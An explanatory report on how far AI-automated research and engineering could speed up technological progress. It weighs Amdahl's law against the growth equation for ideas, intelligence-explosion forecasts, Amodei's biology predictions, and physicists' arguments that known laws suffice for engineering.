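# How far automated research and engineering could speed up scientific and industrial progress, and whether engineering can keep advancing after basic science ends

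## What it means to compress decades of progress

Technological progress is the arrival of new and better products and processes, together with the knowledge that makes them possible. Laboratory findings have often taken decades to become something that millions of people use. The research lag is the time from a research result, or from the spending on research, to practical use. Studies use different starting and ending points, so two figures for the same invention can differ widely and both be correct. AI systems that can do some of the work of researchers and engineers raise the question of how much of this lag is necessary.

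Finishing a thirty-year development in three years means running the whole process ten times faster. The same speedup across all of technology would fit a century of progress into a decade. Part of the thirty years went on thinking: reading, working out a theory, choosing a design, and finding out why the last one failed. AI systems could plausibly do that part much faster, and in many copies at once. Another part went on building and running things, where AI thinking helps indirectly and robots, laboratories and factories help directly. The rest was waiting for a patient to recover, a regulator to decide, or customers to wear out the machine they already owned. Waiting shrinks only when people change the procedure or find a substitute for it, such as a simulation they trust. The possible speedup therefore depends on how much of the time went on each part, which varies a great deal from one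 technology to another.

### Basic research, engineering and production

The usual definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that government statisticians use to count research spending. It defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn how things work, "without any particular application or use in view". Fundamental physics is the narrow part of basic research that looks for the elementary particles, forces and laws. The distinction matters because someone can think fundamental physics is nearly complete and still expect centuries of basic research in biology.

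The manual's other two categories are applied research, which is original investigation with a specific practical aim, and experimental development, which draws on existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes. In the manual's polymer example, chemists who study a class of polymerisation reactions are doing basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to get a polymer with particular mechanical properties is applied research, and scaling the tuned process up from the laboratory bench is experimental development.

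Engineering here means designing, testing and improving products and processes using what people already understand. It includes most experimental development, some applied research, and the ordinary design work that the manual leaves out of research statistics because a skilled designer can be fairly sure of the outcome. Industrial production means making goods in quantity. Statisticians normally count work as research until a prototype has passed its tests and engineers have made the necessary changes. They generally count tooling up a factory, or finding the best settings for an automatic welder, as production. Figures for research spending therefore leave out some of the work needed to put a discovery to use.

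Basic research doesn't always come first, and the manual warns against reading its list as a sequence. In *The Discovery-Invention Cycle*, Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel (2013) use the standard counterexample, the steam engine, to argue against the "linear model", in which scientific research always precedes innovation. They point out that James Watt invented his engine before anyone had postulated the laws of thermodynamics, and that the science then owed a great deal to the engine. The case shows that engineers can get a long way without a theory. It is weaker evidence about a future in which the theory is finished, since Watt worked when there was still plenty of physics left to find.

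### From finding to wide use

Despite that caution about order, splitting a development into the rough stages below is useful because time is spent differently in each one.

| Stage | What happens | What fills most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers establish a new fact about the world | Thinking in mathematics and theory; experiments in most other fields |
| Invention | Someone devises a tool, device or process for a particular purpose | Thinking, with trials at the bench |
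| Prototype | Engineers build and test an original with the features of the final product | Physical work, plus waiting where a test measures wear or ageing |
| Scale-up | Engineers run a pilot plant, then equip a factory | Physical work |
| Approval | Trials and regulators establish that the product is safe and works | Waiting, with short spells of expert judgement |
| Diffusion | Buyers adopt the product and learn to use it | Waiting, and the physical work of replacing what was there before |

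Real cases don't always fit in a single row. The Bell Labs team that discovered the transistor effect had to invent a transistor to demonstrate it, so Narayanamurti and colleagues count that work as both discovery and invention. Some products also skip stages. Software needs no factory and usually no regulatory approval, while a new drug spends years in human trials.

The same AI system would therefore speed up some fields far more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) ties the difference to how quickly and cheaply a field can check whether a result is right. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer verify it, while biologists have to run an experiment. The paper also proposes using AI to reduce the waiting, for example by searching health records for patients who fit a clinical trial. This would shorten recruitment,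 but not the follow-up period in a trial designed to measure how patients are doing two years later.

Even the cognitive parts of research involve a lot of waiting. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided a biomedical research project into nine tasks and classed only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. They asked eight senior researchers about projects that each had led from conception to publication. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and the other eight tasks, classed as "cognitive", took 73% of the time.

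The cognitive tasks in research look like an excellent target for automation, but they include ethics approval and publication, which are mostly waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review per round. An AI tool that helps reviewers read faster would therefore save a few hours, and journals would have to replace the reviewers or reorganise the process around them to save weeks.

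### The limit on speed-up

A simple formula turns these proportions into a ceiling. Suppose that a share f of a project's time can run s times faster while the rest stays as it was. Then the whole project runs faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated part takes f/s. This formula is Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies it to people working with AI agents, traces it to Gene Amdahl's 1967 work on computers with many processors. On those computers, some steps of a program have to run one after another, however many processors are available.

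If 60% of a project's original time goes to work that can be accelerated (f = 0.6), doing that work ten times faster makes the whole project about 2.2 times faster, and doing it a hundred times faster raises that to about 2.46. The project can never become more than 2.5 times faster, however large s is, so a thirty-year development would still take at least twelve years. Finishing it in three years would require f to be at least 0.9 even if the accelerated work took no time. If that work went twenty times faster, f would have to be about 0.95, leaving roughly a year and a half for the work that cannot be accelerated.

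When f is small, even a very fast tool speeds up the whole project only slightly. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from computer hardware design in which writing the candidate design takes a fifth of the time. A tool that does this step twenty times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.235. The one-fifth share is an illustrative assumption. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 PhD students in computer systems research, who spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. Automating both completely would make their research about 1.7 times faster.

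But those students spent the rest of their time on tasks such as formulating the problem and writing the paper, and AI can do some of that too. So a field's f grows as AI systems learn to do more of the work, and a ceiling calculated from this year's f can be far too low for a later system.

Hebenstreit and colleagues use a version of the formula with a separate speed-up factor for each kind of work. Their hypothetical 36-month project consists of 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work that automation can speed up, and 3 months of biological processes, such as cell growth, that cannot be sped up. Doubling the speed of the cognitive and laboratory work, which they considered realistic for 2025 AI, shortens the project to 19.5 months. If the cognitive work goes 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. The three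 fixed months then make up 83% of the total, up from 8%, and better AI could save at most another 0.6 months.

The figures of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published results, many of which were for narrow tasks in favourable conditions. Seven of the eight researchers thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. The example also stops at publication, so it leaves out scale-up, approval and diffusion.

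Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen in sequence and that the project stays the same, but *Between Spark and Silicon* concedes that real workflows are not serial. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites a counterpoint from 1988, Gustafson's law, which says that people with more capacity often do more work in the same time rather than the same work in less time.

Suppose AI let a drug company do its thinking at almost no cost. Its trials would take as long as before, but it could run many more at once if it found enough patients and money. It could also choose better drug candidates, so fewer would fail. Each drug would still take years to reach patients, but more would arrive per decade. AI could therefore raise the rate of progress a good deal while barely shortening the research lag.

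### The growth equation for ideas

For the rate of progress in a whole field or economy, economists use another formula. Its simplest form appears in the work of Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*: growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. In their account the first has been falling while the second has been rising. A fuller version separates two reasons why extra research might buy less than expected:

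rate of progress = constant × (research effort)^λ × (technology level)^(−β)

The technology level is a measure of how good a technology is, such as the number of transistors on a chip or, for an economy, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. The rate of progress is the technology level's percentage growth per year. Research effort is the total research done in a year by people and AI systems, expressed as an equivalent number of human researchers.

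The exponent λ (lambda) represents the parallel penalty. It is normally below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's results and pursue the same promising leads. If λ is 0.75, doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by a factor of 1.7, and raising the rate tenfold takes about 21 times the effort. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold increase takes 100 times the effort.

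The parameter β (beta) represents diminishing returns: the better a technology already is, the more research it takes to improve it by the same percentage again. If β = 2 and research effort stays constant, a technology that has become twice as good improves at a quarter of its former percentage rate.

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. With density doubling every two years over four decades, that is roughly 15% more researchers for each successive doubling. If there were no parallel penalty, β for chips would be about 0.2. So even a small β can go with a very large increase in researchers when a technology improves a millionfold, and a value of β means little unless the measure of progress is also given.

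Together, the two exponents imply that a single jump in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. If research effort rises tenfold and stays there, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2, progress at first runs 5.6 times faster. Diminishing returns then slow it as the technology improves, and progress is back at its old rate by the time the technology is about 2.4 times as good as at the start. Research effort has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace, and in the long run the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. Estimates of a century of progress in a decade therefore depend on AI research effort multiplying year after year.

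Unlike Amdahl's law, the growth equation sets no limit on how much progress can speed up. Under the equation, enough research effort can produce any rate of progress, because it has no term for waiting, laboratories or machines. For that reason, people who expect weak links (tasks that hold back overall progress however much the others improve) reject the equation for large increases in effort. A good part of the disagreement about AI and progress comes from some people using Amdahl's law while others use the growth equation.

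### Four views and five questions

There are four main views. The most ambitious is that AI research effort would deliver a century of progress in a decade. Another is that engineering would go on improving products for a long time even if basic science had little left to find. Some writers focus on production and argue that automated industry could multiply itself quickly with existing technology. The sceptical view is that bottlenecks in experiments, institutions and physical work would keep the speed-up small. A person could hold the second and third views together. The views differ on five questions: how long research has taken to reach use, how much of that delay more work could remove, whether each further improvement takes more research than the last, how much improvement known physics still allows, and what AI has sped up so far.

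## The case for a century of progress in a decade

The most ambitious of the four views starts from the observation that the number of researchers grows slowly, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows very fast. If AI systems learn to do researchers' work, total research effort will start to grow at close to the same rate as AI thinking, and technological progress should speed up too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote it at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They expect AI research effort to catch up with human research effort within twenty years, and possibly much sooner, and the decade to begin soon afterwards.

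### Where the research effort would come from

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth in research effort by AI by multiplying two trends. The computing power companies have for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Together, the two trends allow companies to run 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat 25-fold as a minimum, because a company could also use the computing power to run fewer but smarter models.

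Suppose AI and human effort are equal. Over the next year the AI half grows 25-fold and the human half hardly grows, so the total rises about 13-fold. After that, the human share is so small that the total grows almost as fast as AI effort.

Growth of 25-fold a year may not last, since training runs will eventually hit limits on electricity and chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give two cases for the decade after parity.

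| | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training the largest models | No growth | 2-fold a year |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort | 5-fold a year, ten-million-fold in a decade | 25-fold a year, a hundred-trillion-fold in a decade |

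The aggressive case, unlike the conservative one, includes a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the software that produces the next AI systems.

Both cases depend on more efficient training also making models cheaper to run, and how much cheaper is uncertain. The paper assumes that a tenfold gain in training efficiency makes a model of the same ability ten times cheaper to run. Falling prices support this assumption. But in a footnote, the paper also derives a less favorable rate from research on the best size for language models, in which halving the cost of running a model takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. At that rate, the conservative case produces a rise of about 100,000-fold in a decade instead of ten-million-fold.

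Several of the input trends have changed since March 2025, mostly in ways that strengthen MacAskill and Moorhouse's case. The newer figures come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a doubling time of seven months for the length of task that AI systems can complete, but since 2024 that length has doubled about every three months. They also used a threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency, while a more recent estimate is that it doubles every 4.5 months, or improves a little over sixfold a year.

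Data is the main exception. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. The revised web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* now cautions that returns from scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, seem to be diminishing faster than before.

### Automated AI research

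AI research is probably the first field that would have a large supply of artificial researchers. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at AI research act as a larger research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better chips take time to manufacture.

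They also estimate how large the workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate around ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of human researchers in the world at roughly ten million.

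So AI could match human research effort abruptly once it has the ability, because most of the chips it would need already exist. If a system could do expert research at today's running costs, one company's computers might supply about as much research effort as all the world's researchers. The estimate assumes that OpenAI would take all this computing power away from its customers, and that eight hours on a well-defined benchmark task fairly represents a day of real research.

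Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop:

- Diminishing returns and the parallel penalty apply to AI research as they do to other fields.
- Research needs computing power for experiments and data for training.
- Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest.
- Some steps simply take a long time. A large training run can last three months or more.

They think the loop might overcome all four, but their evidence is uneven. For diminishing returns, they use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the ratio λ/β in three subfields of AI research. If AI does all the research and the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality, progress accelerates whenever this ratio is above 1. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

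In two of the three subfields, however, the range of plausible values extends below 1, where progress would fade. The averaged estimates also put λ at 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of a parallel penalty. This is probably because computing power was growing at the same time and produced some of the progress attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the ratio, and they call the evidence on computing power mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.

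The time each round of improvement takes also matters. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. Rounds are unlikely to keep getting shorter for long, because training runs and experiments take time. But a century of progress in a decade does not require such extreme growth. With four rounds a year, each round would need to raise research effort by only about 50% to reach the fivefold annual growth of the conservative case.

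Chan and colleagues say that even AI systems better than people at everything may not speed up technological progress significantly, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Their paper supports the part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about the supply of research effort, but they leave open how much even a very large supply would advance technology.

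### How much effort a century requires

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort has to rise at least 600-fold over ten years to deliver a century of progress. They define a century of progress as what a hundred years would bring if research effort kept growing at 4% a year and the economy's productivity at about 1.25%, which would make productivity about 3.5 times as high. They use the growth equation for ideas with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues.

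The requirement can be worked out exactly. Under the growth equation, the technology level raised to the power β goes up each year by an amount proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. A decade therefore matches a century when both accumulate the same amount. If effort grows at a continuous rate m during the fast decade, the condition is

e^(4λ) − 1 = (0.04/m) × (e^(10λm) − 1)

The left side is what accumulates over a hundred years of 4% growth, which is where the 4 comes from. The right side is what accumulates over ten years at rate m. β drops out because the fast decade and the slow century cover the same technological progress and so face the same diminishing returns.

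| λ | Rise in effort needed over the decade | Growth per year | Progress in the conservative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold | 2.0-fold | about 310 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | about 280 years |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | 2.8-fold | about 220 years |

With the paper's λ of 0.75, the answer is therefore 2,700, not 600. The paper gets 600 because its footnotes assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, which immediately makes progress ten times faster, and then grows by 40% a year to maintain that pace. Multiplying 21.5 by ten years of 40% growth gives about 620.

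Compounding accounts for part of the difference. A century of 4% growth multiplies effort about 50-fold, but a decade of 40% growth multiplies it only 29-fold, so even with the jump the figure should be about 1,100. Without the jump, it rises to 2,700, because effort that builds up gradually does little in the early years and has to make up for it later. The paper also reports that a numerical check gives growth of around 100% a year. At λ = 0.75, effort that doubles every year produces about 81 years of progress in the decade.

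None of this weakens the conclusion much, because the conservative case has effort growing fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. At that rate, a century of progress would take about five and a half years.

The result depends far more on λ staying constant as effort grows. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. The conservative case assumes that the relationship observed over that range also holds for a ten-million-fold increase. Chan and colleagues warn that such models have been checked only against growth of a few percent a year and might not hold for enormous amounts of research labour.

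MacAskill and Moorhouse give an alternative in a footnote, credited to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would do the easily divided tasks first, and eventually almost all the remaining tasks would have to be done in sequence. They model this by having the rate of progress rise with the logarithm of effort. After a ten-million-fold increase in effort, progress would be about 13 times faster than now, but it would reach that speed only at the end of the decade. The average over the ten years would be about seven times today's rate, or roughly 70 years of progress, before accounting for any diminishing returns. This curve and the one that gives a century of progress both fit the historical record near today's level of effort.

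The choice of baseline has a smaller effect. Population growth will eventually limit the number of human researchers. If human research effort grew by only 1% a year from now on, the next century without AI would contain less progress, and at λ = 0.75 a roughly 250-fold rise in effort would match it.

### Replies to the need for experiments

The growth equation leaves out physical inputs to research, such as laboratories, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge is a real gap. In another footnote, they split research into thinking and physical inputs, with weights of 70% and 30% based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If physical inputs stay fixed, the increase in thinking needed for a century of progress in a decade at λ = 0.75 rises from 2,700-fold to about 80,000-fold. They allow for only a 10,000-fold increase, which they then compare with a supply of ten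 billion in the conservative case, though their table gives ten million.

Ten million is still well above the 80,000 threshold, but the 100,000 implied by the less favourable exchange rate between training and running is only slightly above it. This version of the equation also assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which people who expect weak links reject.

The first argument is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine the rate. On this view, mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could advance fast enough to produce a century's worth of progress, even if medicine and high-energy physics made none.

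The estimate of how much research effort a century of progress requires is based on the productivity of the whole economy, which counts each field by its contribution to output. A theorem adds nothing to output until someone uses it. Counting mathematics as progress in its own right is reasonable, but then we can no longer use the productivity figures to estimate the effort required.

Each sector's weight in the average can also change. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, because people don't buy proportionally more of what it makes. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of national output. Suppose software-heavy fields have a fifth of the weight and run fifty times faster, while other fields keep their current pace. Average progress is then about eleven times faster. If the share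 of software-heavy fields later falls to a twentieth, the average drops to about 3.5 times, even though those fields still run fifty times faster.

Average progress across fields matters little to someone with cancer, who needs progress in medicine. Progress in mathematics or software can substitute for it only where a calculation replaces an experiment, as sometimes happens with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold has produced more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to determine as many as it did in one. They also point out that AlphaFold misses details that are essential to how a drug works and that experiments still reveal. AlphaFold also learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, so a field without similar data can't simply use the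 same approach.

**Better experiments.** AI labour would be so plentiful that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing experiments and analysing the results. AI researchers could also know many fields at once and notice connections that specialists miss. The gain depends on how many of today's experiments could be avoided this way.

If a project now takes eight six-month rounds of experiments, and better choices cut that to two rounds, the experimental work takes one year instead of four. Planning cannot shorten a round below the time the cells or patients need.

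**More laboratories.** Society could also build more equipment, first by moving people into laboratory work and later by using robots. In the paper's equation, increasing physical inputs tenfold by the end of the decade would lower the required rise in thinking from about 80,000-fold to about 30,000-fold. Everything other than labour makes up about 30% of American research spending, so increasing that part tenfold would cost around three times today's entire research budget at current prices. That is expensive but possible, and it would be much cheaper if automated industry could build more of itself. More laboratories let researchers run more experiments side by side, but they don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

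### Amodei's compressed century

MacAskill and Moorhouse list drug development among the fields where progress would be less explosive. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, makes his strongest claim about biology and medicine. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in those fields in five to ten years. The two forecasts therefore support each other less than their similar headline claims suggest.

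Amodei counts the decade from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory equipment and people. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He borrows an idea from economics to judge how much difference this intelligence would make. The "marginal returns to intelligence" in any task, he argues, depend on what else the task needs, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

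Amodei lists five things that limit those returns. The outside world moves at its own speed, and a smarter experimenter can't make cells or animals grow faster. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. Physical laws set absolute limits. He expects most of these constraints to loosen over time, because intelligence can also be used to invent faster experiments or better ways to collect data.

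Amodei guesses that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few researchers tend to make several of them, many came years later than they could have, and most don't depend on one another. His main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which took about 25 years to emerge after biologists first noticed the bacterial system behind it.

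These facts are suggestive, but each has another possible explanation. Researchers who make repeated discoveries often have better laboratories and more funding as well as more talent. And biologists spent some of the 25 years before CRISPR doing experiments. Those who saw the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s didn't know what they were for, and it took laboratory work in the 2000s to show that they were part of an immune system. More intelligence might have prompted those experiments sooner, which would still have been a large gain.

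Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year. He argues that experiments and hardware have an unavoidable delay, and that researchers need to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because many projects could run in parallel.

Clinical trials are the hardest part to fit into a decade. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he expects drugs that work very well to take about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for a few attempts in a decade. But a vaccine trial during a pandemic produces results quickly because many participants are exposed to the virus within months. A treatment for ageing can't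 be tested that quickly, and he accepts that researchers would need better early signs of whether one works.

Amodei has since put more weight on institutions. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* kept the same definition of powerful AI but focused on its risks. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. At that speed, only one attempt fits into a decade. He also warned that AI would overload the system unless governments reformed it. He proposes that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept simulations in place of some animal tests, wide dose ranges and control groups.

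In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their forecast that developers keep scaling up AI without collectively agreeing to slow down.

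## The case that engineering continues after basic science ends

MacAskill and Moorhouse count every kind of progress towards their century, including discoveries in basic science. A less demanding argument needs only better products:

1. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter.
2. Between a known law and a good product lie years of design and testing.
3. AI systems and robots can take over much of that work.
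4. Technology could therefore improve a great deal without any new physics.

Fusion power shows how much engineering can remain after the basic science is understood. By 1952 physicists understood the fusion of light nuclei well enough for the United States to test a hydrogen bomb, but no fusion plant supplies a grid today. Known physical laws are enough to build one, but engineers still need a machine that can confine extremely hot fuel, withstand the neutrons it releases, and make electricity at a price people will pay. It is unclear how typical fusion is, because two American studies of the 1960s, Project Hindsight and TRACES, reached opposite conclusions about how much basic research had contributed to new technology.

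Amdahl's law limits the third step. AI could speed up the design of a reactor wall, but the wall material still has to be exposed to radiation over time to show how it ages. The conclusion also requires an assumption that isn't on the list, that known laws allow products much better than today's. How much better varies by product. Several physicists have defended the first step, which is the most distinctive part of the argument.

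### The laws of ordinary matter

Frank Wilczek, a 2004 Nobel laureate in physics, wrote in *Have We Come to the End of Physics?* (2019) that the principles behind twenty-first-century technologies "were all known by the 1950s". He thought new discoveries in fundamental physics were unlikely to matter much to engineering, chemistry or biology, because the existing foundations seemed more than good enough for those fields. He still expected people to make many useful things from known physics, such as quantum computers.

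Wilczek's dates describe the past, but the physicist Sean Carroll gives a reason to expect the same in future. His reason is based on effective field theories, which work at one scale and sum up everything smaller in a few measured numbers. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) points out that Newton could explain the orbits of the planets without knowing what was inside them. Similarly, quantum mechanics can describe atoms using little more than the mass and charge of each nucleus. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) notes that nobody needs a quantum theory of gravity to describe a cup of tea.

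The Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity, is a theory of this kind. Physicists use it up to a chosen energy, the cutoff, and make no promises above it. Undiscovered heavy particles can affect what happens below the cutoff in only two ways. They can change the values of constants, which physicists have measured anyway, or they can add corrections of roughly this size:

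correction ≈ (energy of the process / cutoff energy)^n, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on

Experiments have tested particle collisions up to about 10^11 electronvolts, so that is a safe cutoff. A chemical reaction involves at most about ten electronvolts per particle, which is one ten-billionth of the cutoff, and the square of that ratio is one in 10^20. The fusion of deuterium and tritium releases about 1.8 × 10^7 electronvolts, so its ratio to the cutoff is about 1 in 5,600 and the square is about 1 in 30 million.

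A tiny effect can matter to engineers. Relativity makes the clocks on GPS satellites run fast by about four parts in ten billion, and without adjusting for this, the positions on a phone would drift by kilometres a day. A correction with n = 1 could be large enough to matter, but the only one that the Standard Model's symmetries allow affects the masses of neutrinos, which barely interact with anything. For ordinary matter the corrections start at n = 2, and in chemistry they are well below what the best atomic clocks can detect.

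Physicists might also have overlooked new light particles that interact weakly. Carroll answers that any particle able to push on an electron can also be produced by colliding an electron with its antiparticle. At CERN's Large Electron-Positron Collider, physicists used such collisions to count the kinds of light particle that interact at least as strongly as neutrinos. They got 2.984 ± 0.008, which fits the three known kinds of neutrino. About 10^21 neutrinos pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one hits anything. A particle that interacts even less would be very hard to use in a machine.

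That leaves heavy particles drifting through space and weak forces that act over a distance. Drifting particles too heavy for today's accelerators to make could number at most about three per litre of space around us, or astronomers would have noticed the extra mass. Any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. A force with a range of a thousandth of a millimetre could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but would still have only 10^−27 of the strength of electromagnetism.

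Carroll thinks the pion, a short-lived particle found in 1947, was arguably the last discovery in fundamental physics that anyone put to use. Any undiscovered particles are likely either to need a multi-billion-dollar accelerator and decay almost at once, or to interact too weakly for anyone to control them.

In a 1965 passage reprinted as *How Will Physics End?*, Richard Feynman doubted that the search for physical laws could keep producing novelty for a thousand years. Physicists might find all the laws, or experiments might become so difficult and expensive that physicists would explain 99.9% of phenomena and make slower, less interesting progress on the rest. Both endings would leave engineers in much the same position, provided that effects that are hard to measure are also hard to use.

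José Luis Ricón, on his blog Nintil, puts the chance that useful fundamental physics is over at "more like 90%". He argues that each fundamental discovery has been less useful than the one before. If we didn't know about the Higgs boson or quarks, we would still have everything around us. Without knowledge of general relativity we would lose GPS, without quantum mechanics we would lose lasers and modern electronics, and without classical physics we would have very little left.

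The comparison is a little unfair to recent discoveries, because engineers have had less time to find uses for them. Suppose useful fundamental discoveries still arrived at random, once every twenty years on average. The chance of seeing none in the 79 years since 1947 would be about 2%. But if engineers might still find uses for discoveries from the past four decades, only the first 39 years count, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 14%. So the record suggests that useful discoveries have become rarer, but it can't support 90% confidence without Carroll's argument from theory.

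### The precedent of the 1890s

The standard reply is that physicists also thought basic science was nearly complete just before relativity and quantum mechanics. The usual example is Albert Michelson, famous for measuring the speed of light, whom people often quote as announcing in 1894 that physicists had discovered all the important laws.

His words that year were more careful. In an address at the University of Chicago, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science* (1894), he said it was "never safe to affirm" that physics had no more marvels in store. But he thought physicists had probably already settled "most of the grand underlying principles" and expected later progress to come mainly from applying them. He also repeated a remark, which he credited to an unnamed eminent physicist, that future truths would lie "in the sixth place of decimals".

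Michelson put it more bluntly in his 1903 book *Light Waves and Their Uses*: "The more important fundamental laws and facts of physical science have all been discovered". By then physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Max Planck had introduced the quantum. Ricón dated this quotation to 1894, having copied it from a book by the physicist David Deutsch, and a reader corrected him in the comments.

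John Horgan, the science journalist who wrote *The End of Science*, says the story that Victorian physicists thought their field was nearly complete is apocryphal. In *The end of science* (1996), an essay adapted from the book, he points out that physicists of the time were still arguing about whether atoms exist. He is right that physicists had no such consensus, but Michelson did hold something close to that view.

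Carroll's better reply is that physicists know an effective field theory's cutoff in advance, so they can trust the theory below it even in situations nobody has tested. In a passage from *The Big Picture* that Ricón quotes, Carroll says Newton had no way of knowing how far his theory of gravity would remain accurate. Newton's law, F = GMm/r², contains nothing to show where it stops working. It turned out to fail where gravity is strong, as in Mercury's orbit close to the Sun, but it could just as well have failed at great distances or high speeds, and physicists could only find out by measuring.

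This holds only if the principles behind effective field theory, including quantum mechanics and relativity, are sound in ordinary conditions. Carroll acknowledges some loopholes. For instance, a force might depend on the overall arrangement of particles, so that a brain would produce it but a melon made of the same particles wouldn't. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this possibility carefully, though he sees little reason to expect such a force.

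The open questions in physics have also changed. In 1894, nobody could explain how the Sun had shone for so long, why hot iron glows red before it glows white, or what holds atoms together in a molecule. These were puzzles about ordinary matter, and solving them led to quantum and nuclear physics. The best-known open questions today concern dark matter, the centres of black holes and the first moments of the universe, and answering them is much less likely to lead to new technology, such as a new kind of battery.

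Engineers also achieved a great deal after 1894 with physics that Michelson already knew. Cars, aeroplanes, radio and the electricity grid rely on classical mechanics, thermodynamics and electromagnetism. Someone who predicted in 1894 that engineering would keep improving without new physical laws would have been right for decades, but would have missed the microchip and nuclear power, which depended on physics discovered later.

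### Three claims about the end of basic science

"Basic science is ending" can mean three quite different things, with very different consequences for engineering.

| Claim | What people would stop finding or making | What would be left for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| No new fundamental physics | New particles, forces and fundamental laws | Known laws, plus everything people go on learning about materials, chemicals and living things |
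| No new basic research of any kind | New understanding of nature at any level, from crystals to cells | Whatever people understood on the day it ended |
| No new technology at all | Better products and processes | Existing designs, which factories could still make in larger numbers |

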